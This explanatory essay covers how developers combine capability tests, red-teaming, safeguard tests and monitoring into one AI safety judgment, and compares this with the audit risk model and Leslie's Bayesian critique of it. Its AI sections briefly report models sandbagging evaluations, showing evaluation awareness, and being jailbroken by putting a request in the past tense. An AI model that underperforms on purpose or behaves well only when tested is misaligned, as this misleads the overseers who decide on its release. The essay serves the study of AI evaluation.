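# Combining evidence from many AI evaluations into one judgment of safety

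## What has to be combined before a model is released

A company that has trained a new general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. That decision rests on an assurance judgment, which is an overall conclusion, with a stated or implied confidence, that the model is safe enough for a given use. No single test measures this, so someone has to work out what many results together show about the model's safety. The developer's staff and some outside testers produce dozens of these results, each about one behaviour under one set of conditions.

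Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5, the document in which it published its pre-release tests, illustrates the kinds of evidence that have to be combined. Anthropic found that, in long conversations, the model's handling of biological weapons had improved but its handling of tracking and surveillance had got worse. When the model worked as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Testers found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request that gets round a model's restrictions). Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, as "low", and released the model. Only some of these findings are reassuring, and they are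 not in the same units.

Most large developers work through the evidence in a similar order. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading AI companies, describes two stages. Assessors first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold tied to severe harm, such as substantial help with making biological or chemical weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both stages require a threat model, a specific account of how the model could lead to serious harm, because assessors use it to decide which capabilities to test.

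### Four kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with some effort to bring out its best performance. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This evaluation covers only whether the model could do this if somebody tried to make it.

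A strong result on such a test is hard to dispute, but a weak one is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have prompted it badly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessors who re-run a developer's evaluation sometimes find that scores shift with small changes of wording that the original team never explored. A model may also sandbag, which means doing worse under evaluation than it would elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, records that researchers have observed this in experiments. The test may also measure the wrong thing. For example, a quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may measure a talent for puzzles.

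Red-teaming is a deliberate search for harmful behaviour or for failures of safeguards. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite the discovery that putting a harmful request into the past tense could be enough to get past a model's safety training. A red team tests whether people with its skill, time and access can make the model misbehave, so others might still succeed where it fails. The team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools all affect what it finds, and Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result can provide.

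A red team's success is also limited evidence that a model is dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that these exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears, without testing whether a user could act on it. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. Without one, readers can't tell whether a transcript of alarming chemistry would add a lot to that person's chances of causing harm or almost nothing.

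Safeguard tests examine the measures that keep a model from causing or enabling harm. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure measures how often the safeguard intervenes, sometimes on harmless requests, but not the share of harmful requests that get past it. To estimate that share, testers have to attack the safeguard, often by red-teaming it, and their results cover only the attacks they tried. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, accordingly uses careful wording, saying that the company has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak.

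A judgment of safety also has to specify the model's safeguards and users. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model's abilities is equally relevant to both releases, but approving one and refusing the other would still be consistent because their safeguards and users differ.

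Monitoring means watching a model in use, both to stop harm and to collect evidence. The records show what the model has done with the people who have used it so far. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers, a problem that no set of exam questions had revealed. A model has no record of public use before its release, so developers rely on earlier models and on their own staff's use of the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Internal records contain little evidence about malicious users, most of whom are outside AI companies. Even after release, some misuse is hard to spot, for instance when a user breaks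 a harmful task into innocent-looking steps.

### From results to a decision

Each kind of evidence leaves a gap that another might fill, but the developer can't settle whether a model is safe just by collecting all four. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that when a red-team report exposes unsafe behaviour, someone must still decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether adequate mitigations exist.

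Estimating harm also requires combining benchmark scores with data on real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test questions or tasks. They found that 81% cover only risks known in advance and 79% reduce safety to a pass/fail rate. They object that people then read this rate as a probability of harm. A refusal rate measures how the model responds to the prompts in the test set, but exposure to harm also depends on how often real users send such prompts. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse by the share of real traffic that such requests make up.

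One analysis weighted the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, by real traffic. The model refused similar shares of self-harm prompts (97.8%) and hateful or toxic ones (95.1%), but after weighting, there were about 1.1 unrefused queries per 100,000 for self-harm and 6.9 for hate and toxicity, a sixfold difference. These figures count queries without accounting for how much damage each one does.

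Developers mostly state the final judgment in words. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between consecutive assessments, because disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Raising the estimate was surely right. It is harder to say how much it should have risen, but probability theory at least provides terms for discussing that.

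### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 models are considered for release and 100 of them are unsafe. (These figures are invented. Nobody has such a count for real AI models, and "unsafe" is rarely a yes-or-no matter.) A model picked at random from the 1,000 has a 10% probability of being unsafe. This is the prior, the probability given to a claim before a piece of evidence is counted.

Suppose test A has a miss rate of 10%, so it catches 90 of the 100 unsafe models and lets 10 through. Suppose also that it never raises a false alarm, so all 900 safe models come out clean. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, and two of them are easy to confuse here. The probability of a clean result given an unsafe model is 10%, but the probability of an unsafe model given a clean result is 10 out of 910, or about 1.1%. A person deciding on release needs the second, which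 is called the posterior, meaning the probability of a claim after taking the evidence into account.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a test result is as evidence. It is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe, which here is 10% divided by 100%, or 0.1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. The odds that the model was unsafe started at 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 90, which is the same 1.1%. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was worthless as evidence. If test A also wrongly flagged a fifth of the safe models, the ratio for a clean result would be 0.1 divided by 0.8, or 0.125, making it slightly weaker evidence of safety.

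Suppose the model also passes a second test, B, which has the same 10% miss rate and no false alarms. B's misses are independent of A's if, among unsafe models, A missing a model does not change the probability that B misses it. In that case, B misses one in ten of the unsafe models that A missed. One of the original 100 unsafe models passes both tests, so the chance that both tests miss an unsafe model is 10% times 10%, or 1%.

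The two miss rates do not guarantee this. Whatever caused A's misses may also cause B to miss. If B misses all ten cases that A misses, the chance of a double miss is 10%. It cannot be higher, because A catches the other 90.

| Of the 10 unsafe models A misses, B also misses | Chance that both miss an unsafe model | Probability that a model is unsafe after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
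| 1 (independent) | 1% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.55% |
| 10 (complete overlap) | 10% | 1.1% |

In the bottom row, the second test adds no information, so the posterior is the same as after A alone. The top row is possible if B is good at catching exactly the unsafe models that A misses. The chance that both tests miss equals A's miss rate times the probability that B misses given that A has missed. Studying each test separately cannot reveal that second probability. Overlap matters more as the number of tests grows. Four tests with 10% miss rates would all miss the same unsafe model 0.01% of the time if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they overlapped completely.

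One reason to suspect overlap among AI tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which could lead it to behave well on every test at once. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the system card, OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous Astra model. Safeguards may overlap too. Developers often justify relying on imperfect safeguards by citing defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as layers of *independent* safeguards, so that when one fails the others still hold. Researchers have to measure how independent real safeguards and tests are.

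### Why auditing is a useful comparison

One way to organise all this is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

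A written argument can still give its evidence the wrong weight, and the AI field has few established ways to check for this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that there is no stable scientific consensus and that safety practices often depart from established risk management. Bengio and colleagues add that developers' safety frameworks have no standardised external audits and typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power.

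Financial auditors have faced this kind of problem for much longer. An auditor cannot check every transaction in a large company. She learns how the business works, tests some of its internal controls, checks a sample of entries and balances, and then signs one opinion on whether the accounts as a whole are free of errors large enough to matter. Her client knows far more about the business than she does, and much of her evidence comes from the client's own records. An outside assessor of an AI developer is in a similar position. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the relevant evidence may be scattered across a developer's internal systems, records and teams, and that assessors working inside the company could cross-check it instead of relying on the documents the developer chooses to share.

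Aviation, perhaps the more familiar example of safety assessment, relies on failure rates from long experience with similar parts, which a developer with a new model does not have. Auditors work from samples and a good deal of judgment. To reason explicitly about how their evidence fits together, they use the audit risk model, which splits the chance of wrongly approving bad accounts into parts that they often multiply. Whether multiplying is safe depends on whether the parts are independent, which also made the difference between 1% and 10% above.

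## How auditors divide the risk of a wrong opinion

The current US standard on this subject is *AS 1101* (2010), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of publicly traded companies. *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. In practice, this means giving a clean opinion on accounts that are wrong in a way that matters.

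The PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, which AS 1101 replaced, says a misstatement matters, or is "material", if it would probably have changed the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. This applies to both mistakes and fraud. Size is important, and an amount that is trivial for one company may be material for a smaller one. A small sum can also be material, for example if it is an illegal payment that could expose the company to a large liability.

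Auditors cannot promise that a set of accounts contains no material misstatement, so they aim for reasonable assurance. Under the PCAOB's standard, they obtain it by reducing audit risk to "an appropriately low level", which the standard does not quantify.

The PCAOB divides audit risk into three parts and applies them to each assertion. An assertion is a specific claim in the accounts, such as that the company's inventory exists or is worth the stated amount. Inherent risk is how susceptible an assertion is to a material misstatement, leaving aside the company's controls. For example, cash is easier to steal than coal, and complicated calculations go wrong more often than simple ones. Control risk is the risk that the company's internal controls, such as required approvals and locked storerooms, will neither prevent a misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the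 auditor's own procedures will miss a misstatement that exists.

Inherent risk and control risk are facts about the company, and the auditor can only assess them. She can change detection risk by choosing different tests, running them at a different time of year or checking more items.

The PCAOB's AS 1101 calls audit risk "a function of" the risk of material misstatement (inherent and control risk together) and detection risk. This means only that audit risk depends on these two risks. The standard adds that the higher the risk of material misstatement, the lower detection risk has to be. It contains no formula, and it does not tell auditors to multiply the risks or require them to express the risks as numbers.

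### Solving for detection risk

The multiplication comes from textbooks, which usually write the model as

AR = IR × CR × DR

where AR is audit risk and the other letters stand for inherent, control and detection risk. For the auditor to approve bad accounts, a misstatement has to arise, get past the company's controls and then get past her. If a misstatement arises 80% of the time, the controls miss half of those, and she misses a tenth of what remains, audit risk is 80% × 50% × 10%, or 4%.

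Auditors mostly run the formula in the other direction. An auditor decides how much audit risk she will accept, assesses the two risks that belong to the company, and solves for the third:

DR = AR / (IR × CR)

The auditor assesses inherent risk separately for each assertion, because one asset can be safe in one respect and risky in another. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, describes a company that makes reinforced concrete supports for expressways, each weighing at least two tons. The supports are very unlikely to be stolen, so the inherent risk for the claim that the inventory exists is low. The risk is higher for the claim about its value, because the company buys special steel rods from a German mill that charges by the kilogram in Deutsche marks. Somebody has to convert lengths and diameters into weights, then marks into dollars, and add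 freight and duty. The pattern is reversed for a financial institution's marketable securities, since they are easy to steal but anyone can look up their price.

Suppose the concrete company's auditor will accept 5% audit risk and assesses control risk at 50% for both existence and valuation. She puts inherent risk at 20% for existence and 80% for valuation. (These numbers are invented.) The formula then allows a detection risk of 5% / (20% × 50%), or 50%, for existence, but only 12.5% for valuation.

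To convert those figures into sample sizes, suppose a material misstatement means that 3% of the items are wrong. Each item she picks at random then has a 97% chance of being right, so the chance that *n* items from a large population are all right is 0.97ⁿ. She needs 23 items to bring that chance below 50%, and 69 to bring it below 12.5%. If she gave no credit for low inherent risk or for the controls, detection risk would have to be 5% and she would need 99 items.

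This assumes that she recognises every error she looks at and that her test can reveal the errors that exist, but neither is guaranteed. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the current standard on audit sampling, points out that asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's records will never reveal a debt that nobody recorded, however many customers she asks.

An appendix to AS 2315 does contain a multiplication, with detection risk split in two:

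AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP is the risk that analytical procedures miss the misstatement. These procedures check whether the totals make sense, for example by comparing them with last year's figures or with the budget (the standard also puts any other relevant tests under AP). TD is the risk that the test of details, which examines individual items, misses the misstatement. An auditor who has settled on the other figures can solve for TD and size her sample accordingly. With a 5% target, inherent risk at its maximum, control risk at 50% and AP at 30%, she can accept a TD of 33%. If she has nothing else to rely on, she can accept a TD of only 5%. In five of the sixteen combinations that the PCAOB tabulates, the other factors already bring the product down to 5% or less, so she may not need the test of details.

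The PCAOB cautions that the model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" and offers it only as something that some auditors find useful when planning. It defines AP as the chance of missing a misstatement that the controls have already missed, and TD as the chance of missing one that both the controls and the analytical procedures have missed. Multiplying is correct under these definitions, but an auditor who estimates each rate on its own is assuming that the failures are unrelated.

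### How inherent risk entered the formula

Auditors relied on samples for decades before they agreed on how to decide how large the samples should be. *Audit sampling* (1983) describes this history. It is a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which wrote US auditing standards at the time. Many auditors examined every transaction until early in the twentieth century, when American companies grew too large for this and auditors began testing a selection. For a long time few of them tied the size of the selection to the quality of the company's controls. In 1955 the institute published the testing plans that several accountants had drawn up for the same case study, and the plans showed no clear pattern.

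The risk formula was an attempt to bring some order to this. It goes back to a 1972 statement on internal control. The version Leslie criticised appeared in the AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1981), a standard with almost the same title as the guide. Auditors know the standard as SAS 39 (Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39). Its appendix defined "ultimate risk" as the product of three factors, CR × AP × TD.

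The formula had no term for inherent risk. According to a footnote that Leslie quotes, inherent risk was difficult and potentially costly to quantify, so it was set "conservatively at one". Audit experience suggested that the true figure was much lower, so the actual risk would ordinarily be less than the formula gave. The appendix used a 5% target as an illustration, but Leslie remarks that it seemed to have become a standard.

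Two years later, the AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983), or SAS 47, made inherent risk a separate component, so the product became IR × CR × AP × TD. Auditors who thought that assessing inherent risk would take more effort than it saved could still set it at the maximum.

Some members of the AICPA's own task force were uneasy about this change, although it seems an improvement on the old formula, which ignored something that every auditor knows to be important. They feared that auditors bidding against each other for work would use inherent risk as an excuse to test less. Leslie, who worked at the accounting firm Clarkson Gordon and sat on the task force, shared the worry. He still thought that auditors had to take inherent risk into account, but argued that SAS 47 did so in the wrong way.

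### Leslie's example

Leslie gives the example of a company whose controls miss 30% of material errors. The auditor's analytical procedures miss 40% of what remains, and her test of details misses 25% of what remains after that. Under SAS 39, the audit risk is 30% × 40% × 25%, or 3%.

Now suppose that inherent risk is 75%, meaning that the company's accounts are more likely than not to contain a material error. SAS 47 multiplies the 3% by 75% and gets 2.25%, so the auditor's calculated risk goes down when she learns that the accounts are probably wrong.

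Imagine 10,000 companies like this one, of which 7,500 have a material error in their accounts. The controls miss the error in 2,250 of them, the analytical procedures then miss it in 900 of those, and the test of details misses it in 225 of those. The other 2,500 companies have correct accounts, and nobody finds an error in them. So nobody finds an error at 2,725 companies, and 225 of these have one. The probability that the accounts are wrong, given that nobody found an error, is therefore 225 out of 2,725, or 8.26%, which is nearly four times the SAS 47 figure.

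The calculation works for any values. The probability that the accounts are wrong given that nobody found an error is the probability of both things together, divided by the probability that nobody found an error. The top of the fraction is the SAS 47 product. The bottom is the same product plus the probability that the accounts were right all along, which is 1 − IR. So

posterior risk = (IR × CR × AP × TD) / [(IR × CR × AP × TD) + (1 − IR)]

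Leslie had published this formula with two colleagues in 1979, and a study group of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants recommended it in 1980. He calls the result the posterior risk, where "posterior" has the same meaning as it did for the clean test results in the previous section. With his miss rates fixed at 30%, 40% and 25%, the formula compares with SAS 47 as follows.

| Inherent risk | SAS 47 product | Probability that the accounts are wrong, given that nothing was found |
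|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 21.3% |
| 99% | 2.97% | 74.8% |

For a company with low inherent risk, the choice of formula hardly matters. As inherent risk rises towards 100%, the SAS 47 product rises to at most 3%, while the probability that the accounts are wrong rises to 100%. That probability should reach 100%, because an auditor who knew that the accounts contained a material error would conclude, on finding nothing, that her tests had missed it.

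The discrepancy arises because SAS 47 multiplies the likelihood ratio of a clean result by the prior probability that the accounts are wrong, instead of by the prior odds. A clean result has a 3% chance of occurring if the accounts are wrong and a 100% chance if they are right, so its likelihood ratio is 0.03. At an inherent risk of 75%, the prior odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.03 gives 0.09 to 1, which is a probability of 8.26%. SAS 47 multiplies 0.03 by 0.75 instead. The prior probability and the prior odds are nearly equal at an inherent risk of 5% (0.05 and 0.053), but at 90% the odds are ten times the probability (9 and 0.9).

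The same arithmetic undermines the claim in SAS 39 that leaving out inherent risk was conservative. The bare 3% is close to the right answer when the odds start at 1 to 1, so an auditor using SAS 39 was in effect starting every company at even odds. This led her to do too much work for good companies and too little for bad ones. Leslie did not accept that the method was cautious overall just because most companies have better than even odds. He argued that losses do not average out over an auditor's clients, and he doubted that such a defense would persuade a court.

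### What the posterior formula takes for granted

The denominator of Leslie's fraction counts every company with correct accounts, which assumes that correct accounts never raise a false alarm. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, objected at the same symposium that analytical procedures in particular will sometimes flag correct accounts. He supposed that they do so 5% of the time and the test of details 10%. Correct accounts then pass both only 85.5% of the time (95% × 90%), so the 1 − IR in the formula has to be multiplied by 0.855. This raises the posterior risk from 0.99% to 1.16% at an inherent risk of 25%, and from 8.3% to about 9.5% at an inherent risk of 75%.

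As with test A in the previous section, false alarms make a clean result weaker evidence. The effect is modest here, and it would be smaller still if the auditor cleared up each false alarm and the company passed in the end. The PCAOB's older standard leaves false alarms out of the definition of audit risk for roughly that reason. An auditor who wrongly suspects an error would normally extend her tests and discover that she was mistaken.

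Kinney briefly makes another correction, which matters more for Leslie's main example. When a company's controls catch an error, Leslie doesn't count the company among those that pass the audit. But the company will ordinarily fix the error, and its accounts should then pass. Kinney works this out only for an inherent risk of 25%, where the correction lowers the posterior risk from 0.99% to 0.80%. The change is far larger at 75%. The controls catch the error in 5,250 of the 10,000 companies. If all of these fix it and pass, 225 of the 7,975 companies that pass have bad accounts, so the posterior risk falls from 8.3% to 2.8%.

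Which figure applies depends on what the auditor knows. Leslie says the auditor has to look into what the controls found. If she finds that they caught no material error, the 5,250 companies are excluded and the figure is 8.3%. If she does not know whether the controls caught and corrected something, 2.8% is closer. Leslie's alarming numbers therefore apply to an auditor who expected an error and found no trace of one, even in the company's own records of mistakes it had caught. That auditor should be worried, while one who can see that the controls found and fixed an error is in a much better position, even though inherent risk is the same for both.

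### Planning the tests and judging the results

The SAS 47 product is the probability, before the audit begins, that the accounts are wrong *and* that every layer of checking will miss the error. It is only 2.25% because most errors, if they exist, will be found. Out of 10,000 such companies, 7,275 have an error that somebody will find. Once the auditor has finished and found nothing, she knows that her client is not one of those 7,275. The 2.25% still counts them among the 10,000, so it understates the risk that her client's accounts are wrong.

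The formula's defenders usually say that it was only an example, meant for planning and not for judging results. This describes the text fairly, and AS 2315 still presents the formula as a planning aid. Leslie replies that the model an auditor uses for planning should be consistent with the one she will need once she has the evidence. He says that under the AICPA's formulas, an auditor who finds no material error never addresses the question again, and the audit objective is "assumed" to have been met.

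His reply seems right, because a plan is only useful if carrying it out produces the intended result. Suppose the auditor in the 75% case wants a risk of 3%. Under the SAS 47 product, she can accept a test of details that misses a third of errors. If she runs that test and finds nothing, the probability that the accounts are wrong is 10.7% under the posterior formula. To reach a posterior risk of 3%, she would have needed a test that misses 8.6% of errors.

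Leslie converts this into sample sizes. The SAS 47 formula requires 0.79 times the SAS 39 sample, and the posterior formula requires 1.77 times. Adding a pessimistic view of the company to the AICPA's formula therefore cuts testing by a fifth, when it should increase it by more than three-quarters. Across 22 other combinations of control risk and analytical procedures that Leslie tried, with inherent risk at 75% or 90% and a target of 5%, the posterior formula required between 1.5 and 5.7 times the SAS 47 sample. For favourable companies the error is smaller, but the SAS 47 formula still requires too little work. With inherent risk at 25% and a 3% target, it requires no test of details, while the posterior formula requires about a fifth of the SAS 39 sample.

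The defence that the formula is only for planning also fits badly with SAS 47. The AICPA states there that auditors need to consider audit risk both when deciding what tests to run and when evaluating the results, so an auditor could understandably use the formula at both stages.

Kinney offers a better defence, arguing that an auditor who strongly expects a material error would probably not run a test designed to accept the accounts if it finds nothing. She would try to estimate the size of the error so that the client could correct it, or have the client search for it first. The formula would then never be used in the cases where it fails worst. Leslie similarly advises that an auditor who expects an error and does not find one should keep looking, because the result contradicts her expectation. He observes that auditors commonly did the opposite, starting with a small sample and enlarging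 it only if errors appeared.

So Leslie and Kinney agree that an auditor shouldn't rely on the product when she thinks the accounts are probably wrong. They disagree about how many auditors needed this warning. Leslie concedes that only a small minority of practitioners used even the simple formulas, and Kinney had never heard of a firm that rejected the formula because it wanted larger samples, though he had heard of one that rejected it because the samples were too large. But Kinney shared Leslie's fear that auditors would count inherent risk twice. He suspected that many had already been allowing for it when they judged control risk under SAS 39 and would now multiply by it again.

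### Errors of every size

Leslie also thinks the posterior formula is wrong. It assumes that a company's accounts are either perfect or contain an error of exactly the material size. Real errors come in every size, and many companies have some error too small to matter.

To see what difference this makes, he replaces the three layers of checking with a single sample of 115 items. If 3% of the population is wrong, the level he treats as material, the sample has a 3% chance of containing no errors, the same as the chance that all three layers miss a material error. With a 75% prior probability of a material error and only two kinds of company, a clean sample leaves a posterior risk of 8.3%, as before. He then spreads the same 75% and 25% over ten error rates from zero to 5.4%, with most of the weight near 3%, and the posterior risk after a clean sample rises to 24.6%.

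The increase comes mainly from the acceptable companies. In the two-state version they have no errors, so their samples are always clean. In the spread-out version most of them have some errors, and a company with an acceptable error rate of 2.25% produces a clean sample only 7.3% of the time. Acceptable companies with clean samples fall from 25% of all cases to 3.4%. Unacceptable companies with clean samples also become rarer, because errors well above the material level are easier to catch, but they fall only from 2.3% to 1.1%. They therefore make up a larger share of the clean results.

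The two-state formula understates the risk more when the likely error rates are closer to the material level. With a 25% prior, Leslie's posterior risk rises from 0.99% to 4.3% if the likely error rates cluster around the material level, but only to 1.7% if they cluster around half of it. In his extreme case, which he admits is unrealistic, half the companies have errors one dollar below the material level and the other half one dollar above it. The posterior risk is then almost exactly 50%, because sampling could not distinguish the two groups.

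All of these distributions are invented, and the 24.6% also depends on a strict rule that accepts the accounts only if the sample contains no errors. Leslie says of his sample-size comparisons that an auditor who expected errors would be foolish to use such a rule. Kinney was not convinced that a continuous range would change the relative sample sizes much, because follow-up studies of an earlier model of his had found no meaningful differences. He added that auditors' guesses about the inputs are so imprecise that the imprecision may outweigh any such refinement. It is reasonable to doubt how much auditors would gain in practice, but the two-state figure is still a poor estimate of the remaining risk because, as Leslie argues, an auditor learns less from a clean sample when the acceptable accounts are nearly as bad as the unacceptable ones.

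Leslie wanted the AICPA to replace the product in the SAS 39 appendix with the two-state posterior formula until somebody produced a continuous version that auditors could easily use. Failing that, he suggested at least a warning that an auditor who expects a material error and finds none should ask whether she has done enough. Neither the formula nor the warning appears in the appendix today, where the PCAOB still gives the product IR × CR × AP × TD. The PCAOB defines two of the four factors by what the earlier checks have already missed, but then calls them "independent risks".

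## Where the audit model fails when its risks are linked

An auditor who assesses each risk separately and then multiplies them assumes that the risks are independent. Cushing and Loebbecke criticised this assumption in *Analytical Approaches to Audit Risk* (1983), a survey of the formulas then in use. Prinsloo (2008) sets out their objections in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*. Inherent risk depends partly on controls, because a company with a culture of honesty makes fewer misstatements in the first place. The auditor's tests also depend on controls, because she runs them on records that the controls are meant to keep accurate. Cushing and Loebbecke concluded that an auditor who ignores these links could accept much more risk than she intended.

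Several different things can link the risks, and they don't all have the same remedy.

### The same controls miss more when errors are common

Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler explain how control risk can depend on inherent risk in Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000). They describe two firms with identical controls, where firm A has a higher inherent risk than firm B. An auditor who looks only at the controls will give both firms the same control risk. She should give firm A a higher one, because more misstatements arise there and the same controls are therefore more likely to let one through.

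Suppose a reviewer at each firm catches any given material error 90% of the time. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) When things go wrong at firm B, the firm makes one material error, which has a 10% chance of getting past the reviewer. Firm A makes three. If the reviewer catches or misses each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

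Suppose that firm A's inherent risk is 80% and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If she uses firm B's control risk of 10%, she calculates an 8% chance that an error reaches her and accepts a detection risk of 62.5%. With the correct control risk of 27%, that chance is about 22%, and she can accept a detection risk of only 23%. Under the sampling assumptions of the previous section, she would check only 16 items when she should check 49.

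Leslie suggests that an auditor who expects errors should first look at what the company's controls have been catching. If the controls have caught nothing, the auditor has reason to doubt that they work, however well designed they appear.

### One cause can raise every risk

The controls at firm A were sound but had more errors to catch. A different problem arises when one fact about a company both makes errors more likely and weakens the checks on them. Dusenbury and his co-authors give the example of aggressive management, which could raise both inherent and control risk. Morton and Felix (1991), whom Prinsloo quotes, argue that management's integrity also affects detection risk. A manager who is desperate to report a profit might record sales too early, overrule the employee who should have stopped it, and then mislead the auditor about it.

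In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies, 2,000 have aggressive managers. In those 2,000, a material error arises 80% of the time, the controls miss 80% of the errors, and the auditor misses 50% of the errors that the controls miss. In the other 8,000, these rates are 20%, 20% and 10%.

| | Aggressive managers | Other managers | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
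| A material error arises | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| The controls miss it | 1,280 | 320 | 1,600 |
| The auditor misses it too | 640 | 32 | 672 |

Undetected errors remain in 672 of the 10,000 companies, or 6.7%. An auditor who averaged each risk over all the companies would get an inherent risk of 32%, a control risk of 32% and a detection risk of 18%. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, less than a third of the true figure.

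Multiplying still gives the right risk within each group, 32% for companies with aggressive managers and 0.4% for the rest. So when a common cause, a single fact, could make several checks fail together, the auditor can find out whether it is present and assess all three risks accordingly. This is harder when managers hide what they are doing. Shibano (1990) objected that the theory behind the model leaves out the possibility that the client is trying to deceive the auditor. According to Prinsloo, Shibano argued that procedures that work well against honest mistakes may not work against deliberate misstatements.

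Some evidence from real audits suggests that errors and weak controls go together. Kreutzfeldt and Wallace (1990) studied 260 audits by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and found that more than half of their measures of the control environment, which includes how a company organises and manages its staff, were significantly related to how often errors turned up. They acknowledged that some of these measures might instead reflect inherent risk. Bédard (1990) noted that auditors test less where they think controls are strong, so they may find fewer of the errors that are there. That would make controls seem more effective than they are.

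### Tests that repeat each other

Even if the auditor has assessed the company correctly, two of her tests may fail for the same reason. Cushing and Loebbecke's example was analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's figures with earlier ones. This comparison works only if the earlier figures were right and nobody has adjusted the current ones to look normal. If someone has, a test of details that relies on the same falsified records may miss the fraud too.

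Suppose 1,000 companies each have a material error that their controls have missed. Analytical procedures miss 30% of these errors, and the test of details misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, both miss the error in 60 companies, or 6%.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 companies have forged records that fool both tests. The overall miss rates are still 30% and 20%, so among the other 900 companies the analytical procedures miss 200 errors and the test of details misses 100. If those misses are unrelated, both tests miss the errors at about 22 of these companies. Adding the 100 forgeries makes about 122, or 12%, which is twice the 6% the auditor calculated.

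Taking a larger sample from the same records would reduce the 22 but not the 100. She needs evidence that the forger could not access. Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008), in *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, rank evidence roughly by this standard. A bank's confirmation of a cash balance ranks highest if the bank sends it straight to the auditor. A bank statement that has passed through the client's hands ranks lower, because the client could have altered it, and a reconciliation that the client prepared ranks lowest.

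Outside evidence doesn't remove every overlap, because the same auditor usually interprets all the evidence. If she misunderstands when the company is allowed to record a sale, she may accept a wrong figure in both tests. Alderman and Tabor (1989), whom Prinsloo also cites, count misinterpreted results and badly chosen procedures as part of detection risk, separate from the risk from checking only a sample.

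### When the product is too high

The links described so far make the product too low, but links can also make it too high. Leslie shows why with the two businesses from the previous section, the financial institution that holds securities and the manufacturer of two-ton concrete supports.

Leslie argues that managers generally aim for a fairly constant, low risk of error and add controls where the inherent risk justifies them. A financial institution's securities would soon disappear if employees left them lying on tables in the office, so it needs a vault, armed guards, and a rule that whoever looks after the certificates does not also keep the records. It might even hold 900,000 Ford shares on a single certificate, which a thief would find almost impossible to sell. A manufacturer whose yard is at little risk of theft would waste money on a fence, an alarm and attack dogs. If Leslie is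 right, the businesses with the highest inherent risk will tend to have the lowest control risk.

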